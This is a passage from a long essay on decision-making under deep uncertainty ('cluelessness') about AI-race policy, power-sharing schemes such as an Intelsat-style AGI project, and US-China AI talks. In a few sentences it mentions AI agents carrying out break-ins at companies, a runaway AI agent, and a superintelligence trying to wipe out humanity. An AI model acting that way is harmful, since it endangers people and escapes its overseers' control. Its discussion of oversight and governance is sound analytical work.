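1. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect A's value to be higher, lower or the same.
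3. Our understanding of any two actions really is that coarse.

### Why a range, and what it leaves open

"America leads and avoids catastrophe" covers an enormous variety of futures. Digital minds might flourish in some and suffer in others. To give them all a single value, such as the 1 or 0.7 in her formula, the analyst would have to know how likely each future is and how good it would be, and she hasn't thought of most of them. DiGiovanni therefore uses a range, like the one for the urn of black and yellow balls, and more thought would not necessarily reveal a true figure within it.

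Suppose A's advantage over B lies between −2 and +5. As with the bets on red and black, neither is better, but they aren't equally good either. If we improve A by 1, the range runs from −1 to +6, which still includes zero, so neither is better yet. Only an improvement of more than 2 would make A better. An analyst may therefore find a small new argument for an American lead that is correct and still not know whether her policy makes the future better or worse.

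We can sometimes tell which of two options is better even if we can only estimate a range for the value of each. Most people know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing the height of either. A participant in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, an August 2026 forum discussion, pointed out that this can work even when the ranges overlap. If B could be worth anything from −10 to 10, but A is worth exactly 1 more than B under every reasonable set of probabilities, A is better.

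### When intuition is enough

People are right to eat sandwiches even though nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them. DiGiovanni offers two reasons to trust intuition in such cases. We understand quite well how food affects the body, and people have a long record of success with similar decisions. Either reason can keep the range of plausible estimates narrow enough to reach a verdict.

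For the far future we have neither. No one has seen a superintelligence or a civilisation that spans galaxies. A decisive period only five or ten years away wouldn't be much easier to foresee, since AI might squeeze a century of change into that time. The analyst would then be about as well placed as someone in 1900 trying to foresee 2000.

People who tried to improve the distant future or help huge numbers of beings have also discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill imagine that medieval people who wanted to help the far future might have spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering the benefits of science. More recently, some animal advocates persuaded people to eat less beef, then realised that this could increase suffering if people ate chicken instead, because it takes far more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. DiGiovanni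 infers that we are probably missing other, equally important considerations.

One of his examples is helping America win the AI race, which people have long known could make the race worse. Lately, effective altruists and rationalists (a related online community) have also become less sure that an American project would be much better than a Chinese one. This doubt only reduces the expected benefit of an American win, but the harms of competition may now outweigh the benefit that remains.

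For instance, suppose the push raises America's chance of control from 80% to 85%. The future is worth 0.10 under America and 0.06 under China, with an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe under each. If the push also adds one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, its total value is about +0.0007. If the Chinese future turns out to be worth 0.08 instead, the total is about −0.0002, so the push does harm even though the American future is still better.

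DiGiovanni gives a similar example about nationalisation. In 2024, many people who worried about AI risk became more sympathetic to the government taking over American AGI projects to beat China. But if China is unlikely to have enough computing power to win, nationalisation might mainly make a coup easier.

In *AMA*, a July 2026 question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, one participant doubted that such reversals show unawareness. Nick Bostrom had in 2011 named the danger of drawing attention to harmful ideas, and a 2007 post had raised the problem with eating less beef, so the participant argued that people knew about these risks but misjudged them. The participant also thought that effective altruists now mostly refine old considerations and rarely discover new ones. DiGiovanni replied that people had known about the risks only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they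 hadn't seen exactly how things would go wrong.

For the American lead, the participant seems mostly right. People have been discussing races and the abuse of power for years. But they still disagree about how much these dangers matter, so a lack of new ideas doesn't show that the analyst's estimates are good.

### What could reverse the verdict on an American lead?

DiGiovanni thinks we are clueless because of considerations we know something about, but not enough to weigh. He doesn't claim that the bare possibility of a surprise makes us clueless. It's therefore worth separating considerations backed by evidence or a clear mechanism from those that are merely possible.

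| Consideration | Effect on the case for a push | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals hurry when they fall behind | Weakens it | Specific: Google changed its plans within weeks of ChatGPT's release |
| Chip controls speed up China's own chip industry | Weakens it | Specific: China already prefers domestic chips, though it might have done so anyway |
| An American leader uses AI to escape the control of Congress and the courts | Weakens it | Specific mechanism, but no case yet |
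| China attacks to protect its nuclear deterrent | Weakens it | Specific mechanism, seen only in games |
| A longer lead leaves time for safety tests | Strengthens it | Specific mechanism, but current American policy makes it doubtful |
| AI makes Chinese autocracy permanent | Strengthens it | Specific mechanism, but no case yet |
| A near-disaster frightens the world into being careful | Could do either | Weak: companies paused for a while after the break-ins of 2026 |
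| Alien civilisations treat us according to our values | Could do either | Merely possible |
| We live in a simulation, and its makers react to what we do | Could do either | Merely possible |

The specific considerations alone leave the sign unknown. Even someone who ignores aliens and simulations as too speculative doesn't know whether a push to change who controls advanced AI raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe.

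DiGiovanni thinks we have reason to doubt that unforeseen considerations cancel out. In *AMA*, a participant compared them to an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards grey, another equally biased towards black. If you draw a coin at random and toss it, the chance of grey is exactly one half, even though you know nothing about that coin's bias. DiGiovanni accepts this about the coins, but says the possibilities that occur to us are not a random sample, because we tend to notice the ones we find interesting. The ones we miss may therefore mostly favour one side, and we can't tell which.

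That is a good reason not to assume that the unforeseen effects balance exactly, but it doesn't show how far from balanced they are. The same participant asked whether there is any limit to how much this bias could widen the range. If the limit is low, we could still know the sign of a policy with a very large foreseeable benefit, but the analyst's policy doesn't have a benefit that large.

### Is a good guess better than nothing?

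In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held an essay competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, which PhilEvents' *CFP* announced to philosophers. *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred, 2026) reports that the competition received 76 essays, but the three judges didn't award the largest prize, of up to $50,000, because none had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the judges and the other two, Andreas Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, had also written about cluelessness.

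One of the best-known replies, which predates the competition, appeals to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. They predict wars and elections much better than chance, often without working through every way events could unfold, so perhaps they could also judge AI policies. DiGiovanni answers that wars and elections depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, and that superforecasters' estimates of AI risk still differ by several orders of magnitude after long debates. Judging a policy also requires comparing the tiny chance that it prevents a catastrophe with the tiny chance that it causes one. In *AMA*, he doubts that we would escape cluelessness even if AI made us much better at predicting events a few years ahead.

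His answer is stronger for those of the analyst's numbers that can be checked later. Forecasters could help her estimate whether a chip rule will lengthen the American lead by 2028, and she could then see whether they were right. No one will ever be able to check their estimates of what an American or Chinese future is worth.

Another reply is that if an analyst's hunches about the long run are right even 51% of the time, following them is better than tossing a coin. DiGiovanni objects that we don't know they are right more than half the time, because something other than the truth may shape them. If a hunch could be right anywhere from 45% to 55% of the time, a bet that wins 1 when it's right and loses 1 when it's wrong has an expected value anywhere from −0.1 to +0.1.

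Patriotism alone wouldn't bring the figure below 50%. The analyst would do worse than chance only if they favoured an American lead more often when it was harmful than when it was helpful. This could happen if international tension made people more patriotic and also made a race more dangerous. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, so the lower end of the range is a guess.

In the comments on *Cluelessness*, a reader argued that none of this matters in practice. The analyst should follow her original plan whether or not the argument is right, because even if it is, no other plan is better. Others replied that she chose the plan for its consequences, and the argument takes that reason away. Her other reasons, such as her duties to her family and to people alive today, might favour a different job. The reader's advice works only if those other reasons balance out, which is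 rarely true of a decision about five years of someone's life.

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* expresses doubt that it's worth trying to work out the effects of a malaria donation more than about 30 years ahead. That may be good advice for a donor who wants to save children now, but the analyst can't follow it if her main reason for supporting the policy is its effect on the far future.

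### Where does cluelessness begin?

If intuition is reliable for sandwiches but not for the far future, it must stop being reliable somewhere in between. Jim Buhler's short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* explores where. Its passengers try to get off before the train reaches a country where people's views about the impartial good are no better justified than the opposite views. At the first stop, they decide whether to press a button certain to end humanity. At later stops, they decide whether to prevent a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe everyone out, then whether to prevent a group of bioengineers from trying the same thing. Much further on, they try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

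Each stop adds ways for good intentions to backfire. The story compares these to the "Smokey Bear effect", in which putting out every small fire makes a forest more vulnerable to a large one. Similarly, people who survived an attempt to exterminate them might become much better at preventing the next one.

We can imagine similar stops for control of AI. At the first stop, a perfectly obedient superintelligence will go to either a known sadist or a kind person tonight. At a later stop, it will go to either Washington or Beijing. The analyst's policy is further on. It might lengthen a lead by a few months, but it might also speed up a race or make a coup easier. The first choice is easy, and the second is harder but still doesn't involve a race.

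DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree. In his view, cluelessness begins when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. That boundary is vague, but the analyst's policy seems to be a clear case of cluelessness. Changing her estimate of the extra risk by a percentage point or two can reverse the sign of the policy's effect, and no evidence rules out either estimate.

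DiGiovanni's claim about all real choices is much harder to accept. One participant in *Cluelessness Critiques Week* asked about the choice between killing the 100 people expected to do most to reduce our uncertainty about which actions are best and giving them $10 million. DiGiovanni thinks that other moral reasons settle this choice, but that the total consequences remain unclear. Another participant asked whether he had ever done anything that he should have preferred on impartial grounds, even not kicking a puppy. He said he thought not. The only exception he allowed was an artificial example about someone trapped in a box, and he couldn't think of a real case like it.

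*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* agrees that judging the long run is difficult, but says it's premature to conclude that nobody could reach a reasonable view, however carefully they investigated. DiGiovanni's position is slightly weaker than this conclusion. In *AMA*, he says that enough evidence and good enough theories could in principle end our cluelessness, though the bar is very high, and he guesses that we are slowly getting better at predicting long-term outcomes.

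Many people will take the puppy example as proof that one of his premises is false, and they may be right. But someone who is sure that kicking puppies makes the world worse still doesn't know whether an American lead makes it better, because there is hardly any reason to kick a puppy but there are serious reasons both for and against pushing for a lead.

### Can we set the unclear effects aside?

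*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, one of the competition essays, argues that we need not begin with an action's total consequences. In its example, a donor considers giving £1,000 to an anti-malaria charity. Losing the money is a modest reason not to give. Good evidence that such charities save children is a strong reason to give. The saved children may also eat animals that suffer, which could be a very large reason against giving, but nobody knows how large. The essay argues that this uncertainty should make the donor less confident but does not remove the reason to give that she understands.

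A commenter pointed out that the result depends on how we group the effects. If we separate the children from all the animals and ignore the animals because their overall welfare is unclear, the donation is good. If we separate the animals that the saved children will eat from everything else, and ignore everything else, including the children, because the overall effect on it is unclear, the donation is bad.

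The analyst could do the same. She might focus on the people who would escape Chinese surveillance, or on those who would die if a race led to catastrophe, and call the rest unclear. Depending on which group she chose, she would reach opposite verdicts from the same facts.

In 2025, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues proposed a more principled method called bracketing, which sets aside the effects we are clueless about. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends a version that compares how each individual would fare under both options, ignores everyone for whom neither option is clearly better, and adds up the effects on the rest.

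Suppose that A and B affect only Ann, Ben and Carl, and that nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain:

| Option | Ann, Ben and Carl's welfare if it rains | Their welfare if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Ann is better off under A whether or not it rains. A is better for Ben only if the chance of rain is above two thirds, and better for Carl only if it's below one third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore ignores Ben and Carl and chooses A because it's better for Ann. But total welfare is 11 under A and 20 under B in either case. Top-down bracketing avoids this result by looking for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so it chooses B.

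Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version. "Impartial Partially" replies that persons are the source of our reasons to help, and that only Ann has a complaint if we choose the wrong option for her. One of the judges wasn't fully convinced. If we call whoever would get 20 under B "Twiggy", A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so the answer depends on how we pick out individuals.

Our actions also affect who will exist. Clifton gave the example of Alice, who will have a happy life if we choose A and never exist if we choose B. If never existing counts as a welfare of zero, A is better for her, and she must be included in the total. But huge numbers of other possible people would be better off under B, so the total is unclear again.

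Bracketing has a further problem with AI. In the malaria case, most of the unclear effects fall on animals or on people in the distant future, and we can at least try to separate them from the effects on the child. But a push for an AI lead might cause or prevent a catastrophe within the lifetimes of most people now alive. If we don't know which, we don't know whether the push would help or harm almost any of them. Bottom-up bracketing would then ignore nearly everyone, and might base the choice on the effects on a few people who will die before advanced AI arrives.

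### What can the analyst still do?

Some of the competition essays accept ranges of probabilities and still try to derive guidance from them. Suppose that pushing for a lead is worth +10 on optimistic probabilities and −8 on pessimistic ones, while campaigning against the push is worth −8 and +10 respectively. Doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Tossing a coin to choose between pushing and campaigning has an expected value of +1 on either set of probabilities, so doing nothing is ruled out. One of the winning essays uses this kind of reasoning to rule out options that aren't best on any reasonable view, and to recommend an option that is best on at least one such view.

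A judge considered this too weak a reason to override other moral views. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one reasonable set of probabilities but terrible on another, which favours leaving and campaigning for a pause.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, suggests grading preferences instead. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If A's advantage could be anything from −2 to +5, the measure is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43, which moderately favours A. But if the lower end is −6, the measure is about −0.09, which slightly favours B. The ends of such ranges are very vague, as another judge objected, so the grade will often be vague too.

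The analyst might try to learn more and save her resources until she does, but even this could backfire. According to a comment on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, saving gives more power to whoever decides later, and they might use it badly. If she spends five years gaining influence in Washington, her successor could use it to start the race she feared. New information can also widen her range of estimates instead of narrowing it. Still, ordinary prudence favours checking the facts before spending five years on a policy, whether or not checking improves the far future.

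DiGiovanni stresses that cluelessness applies only to impartial altruism and other very far-reaching values. Honesty, compassion and concern for people alive now can still guide us. About eight billion people are alive, so each extra tenth of a percentage point of near-term extinction risk means about eight million expected deaths. The analyst can care about that without a theory of the far future, but she still needs to know whether her policy raises or lowers the risk, which people dispute.

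Concern for living people gives clearer guidance when a measure has a direct purpose. A ban on selling surveillance equipment to the police in Xinjiang could protect particular people from abuse, regardless of who builds superintelligence. Requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents could help other companies defend themselves. Such measures may also have enormous unforeseen effects, but their supporters don't have to claim that those effects are good.

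The analyst might also support chip controls because they slow China's military, and she can defend them on that basis. If the long-run sign is indeterminate, she shouldn't tell donors that the controls improve the far future, and she can't use the far future to justify misleading Congress or risking a war over Taiwan.

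## Are power-sharing arrangements easier to judge than a choice of winner?

The analyst could stop backing a country and spend her five years trying to stop anyone from winning outright. She might help design a joint AI project, or get an expiry date written into a treaty. This work doesn't seem to require a view on whether America or China would use AI better. If nobody knows whom to trust, it may be safer to give no one full control and to leave later generations able to undo our decisions.

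MacAskill collects several proposals of this kind in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He hasn't vetted them deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

### Building it together

The most ambitious proposal is a single AI project run by several governments. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. Other countries were more willing to join because these first terms were temporary. Votes were proportional to investment, and an American company began with 61%. After five years the members started negotiating permanent terms, which came into force in 1973 and capped any member's vote at 40%. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, prefer this model to the Manhattan Project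 or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

Members of an AI project could contribute chips, money and researchers in return for votes and profits. Each could hold an encrypted part of the finished model, so that none could run it alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) even drafts a treaty, though its author calls it work in progress.

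Intelsat is a single case, and people cite it because it succeeded. In the same decade European governments jointly built a rocket called Europa, with Britain making the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. The British stage worked, but Europa never put a satellite into orbit. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991 and helped set up a rival network. A rival superintelligence project might do harm, though the rival satellite network did none.

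The voting rules would also matter far more than Intelsat's did. Whoever trains a superintelligence has to decide whose orders it follows, and the project's board is the obvious choice. If the AI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, the board in effect governs the world. A note summarised in Forethought's *Article Series* therefore recommends a coalition of democracies on explicitly temporary terms, with major benefits for the countries left out.

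If five democracies each have a 10% chance of falling to an autocrat before lock-in, giving one of them sole control of AI means a 10% chance that an autocrat gets it. If the five have equal votes and fail independently, autocrats would need to control three of them, and the chance is about 0.9%. Nobody has to know which of the five is most reliable. But if America held 61% of the votes, or if the computers running the AI were in America and its president could ignore the board, the chance would return to about 10%. The failures also might not be independent, because one political movement could sweep through several countries at once.

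America's allies could protect themselves by making more of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already control essential parts of the supply chain, and chip factories are slow to build, so these countries could bargain for a share of control over advanced AI early in an intelligence explosion. Their bargaining power would fade once America no longer needed them.

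Power could also stay divided within one country, among several companies that are all bound by the law. The government would buy military AI from more than one of them. It would not pool their computing power, though MacAskill thinks pooling would quickly triple the amount available for the largest training runs. This arrangement makes it harder for one company's hidden loyalties to reach every agency, but it also preserves the commercial rivalry that helped to weaken the companies' safety promises.

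### A deal with China

MacAskill suggests that China might let America go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for credible promises to share power and benefits and to respect Chinese sovereignty. Each side could check on the other by tracking chips and AI researchers. He argues that America should want this deal too, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

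The deal may also let the analyst avoid judging which country's future is better. Suppose the American future is worth 1 and the Chinese one 0.7, and that value adds up in proportion to each country's share. An 80% chance of an American future and a 20% chance of a Chinese one is worth 0.94 on average. A guaranteed split of 80% to America and 20% to China is also worth 0.94, and the two would still match if the Chinese future were the better one. When the shares match the odds, the deal doesn't change how much control either side can expect, so the analyst can judge it by its effect on the risk of catastrophe. If the deal cuts that risk from 20% to 19%, it is worth +0.0094.

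But if America would have won 90% of the time, an 80–20 split gives China more than the 10% it could have expected. The average value falls from 0.97 to 0.94, and the deal has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 2.6 points to break even. Judging the deal then requires the analyst to compare the two countries again.

China would also need a reason to believe the promise, because China couldn't enforce it against a superintelligence. In 1946 America offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the two countries never agreed.

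An agreement to go slowly might be easier to keep than one to share the winnings. MacAskill thinks spies would soon notice if either country sped up, so the countries would face the same choice again and again and could punish cheating. Suppose restraint by both gives each country 3 points a round, racing by both gives 1, and a country that cheats gets 5 for one round before the other finds out and both race for good. If w is the chance that there will be another round, restraint pays when

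3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which means that w must be at least one half. That is plausible for building power stations, which satellites can see. But if a secret burst of software progress could win outright before anyone noticed, there would be no later rounds and cheating would pay.

### Commitments that expire

Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill would add expiry dates to major new laws and institutions, particularly those governing the rights of AIs and the ownership of space, where he thinks nobody yet knows enough to decide well.

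If progress runs at ten times its normal pace, a law that must be renewed every 20 years will go through two centuries' worth of change between renewals, and lock-in may come before the first one. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a set amount of computation.

Expiry dates are a good safeguard when a commitment grants power, but they are risky when it prohibits something. If a law gives a president emergency control of the AI laboratories, he loses that control when the law expires. But if a treaty forbidding the seizure of other star systems expires, the seizures can begin, and a single country can cause this by refusing to renew. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

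Agreeing on a date to renegotiate doesn't guarantee that members will have a free choice when it arrives. Intelsat's members could bargain in 1969 because none of them had become all-powerful since 1964. If one member of an AI project became all-powerful before the renegotiation, it could dictate the permanent terms.

### One good decision-maker or several?

MacAskill also gives an argument for concentrating power. Suppose the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they divide up space, so that failing at one can ruin everything else. Take two factors, each worth 1 if someone gets it right and 0 if not. A single decision-maker who gets both right half the time, and both wrong otherwise, produces an average value of 0.5. If two independent people each decide one factor and are right half the time, the average is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.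 The single decision-maker would still do better if they were right only 30% of the time. With five factors, the single decision-maker's average is still 0.5, while five people deciding one factor each average about 0.03.

This relies on one person's successes going together. If being right about digital minds made someone no more likely to be right about space, a single decision-maker would also score 0.25. It also assumes that the two people divide up the decisions, when they could make each one jointly. Suppose each person is sound on everything half the time and on nothing otherwise, independently of the other:

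| Arrangement | Average value |
|---|---|
| One person decides both factors | 0.50 |
| Each person decides one factor | 0.25 |
| They decide both together, and the sounder argument wins | 0.75 |
| They decide both together, and either can block a good decision | 0.25 |

Sharing power can be much better or much worse than giving it all to a person chosen at random, depending on how the people who share it settle disagreements.

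The model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. If an unsound ruler produced a future worth −1 instead of 0, one-person rule would average 0. Two people who stopped each other's cruelty would then do better, even if they agreed on little else.

MacAskill discusses the model under the heading of empowering "responsible actors", but then gives reasons to be wary of empowering them. People resist attempts to take power from them more than attempts to get everyone more of what they want. Someone who didn't know which side they would be on would also choose to increase the total benefit rather than one side's share. He thinks there is a good chance that people's moral views will converge in the futures with most at stake, so it matters less that one's own values win. He doesn't treat these reasons as decisive, because abolitionists and suffragists spent decades building influence before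 they could change anything.

His remaining reason is self-doubt, since people who gain power may not use it as nobly as they expected and may be wrong about who can be trusted with it. The donors who backed OpenAI as a safer rival to Google had good information about its founders and still didn't foresee what it would become. But people who design power-sharing arrangements have the same reason to doubt themselves. If they can't tell which leader is trustworthy, they may also be unable to tell which voting rule will let the sounder argument win.

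### How sharing could go wrong

In eighteenth-century Poland, any member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed members to do it, Poland couldn't raise a proper army, and by 1795 its neighbours had divided up the whole country. In an AI project, the effect of deadlock would depend on what happens when members can't agree. Deadlock would cause delay, which might be safe, if every new training run needed their agreement, but it could be fatal if a dangerous system kept running until they agreed to stop it. Members might also use threats to get their way, as parties to a moral trade could.

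Spreading power among separate projects also puts dangerous systems in more hands. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With one project, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95%, and with five it is 77%. The future with five would have to be about 23% better to make up for this.

A coalition that excludes China leaves a rival in place, along with the danger of a race or a war. A single worldwide project would avoid that danger, but if a small group captured it, no rival would be left to resist. MacAskill favours plans in which one country leads but divides power at home, democracies lead together, or the whole world takes part, but he doesn't claim to know which is best.

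Nobody has ever shared control of anything like a superintelligence, so the analyst would foresee only some of the ways these arrangements could fail. We therefore don't know whether "spread power" is good or bad as general advice. Particular features are easier to judge. For example, making AI systems answer to three officials instead of one seems unlikely to improve a usurper's chances, as long as any one of the three can still order a shutdown.

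### What governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" and Beijing writes "AI".

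The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that their agreement on military AI would not change the competition for supremacy, The Straits Times reports. It isn't clear whether the November round took place.

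The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow.

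A channel like this is easier to judge than a joint project because it shares warnings without changing who holds power. A country that learns early of a runaway AI agent can protect its hospitals regardless of who leads in AI, although a false alarm could make a crisis worse.

Wider agreements are less developed. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, but neither can stop a country from building any AI system. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump ruled out global AI regulation, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

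### Slowing down together

AI companies have also proposed joint restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he published a second essay with proposals for Congress. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that they include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. No new laws followed in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

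David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies can afford to comply with its rules. If he's right, the plan would slow AI but leave fewer companies in control of it. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that its racing pushes others to race too.

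The companies may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a case by four paying AI subscribers. They accept that each company may slow down alone, but say that doing so by agreement breaks antitrust law. Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks about a slowdown or at least make them possible.

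America might be able to slow down without China's agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely, for instance by training on American models' outputs. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce the American lead. But if American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese laboratories would also wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

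If the delay didn't change the gap, δ in the analyst's formula would be close to zero, and she could judge the delay without deciding which country deserves to lead. She would still have to consider who uses the models during the delay. A company that holds back a model for six months can keep using it internally, which would prolong the exclusive access that could help a small group stage a coup.
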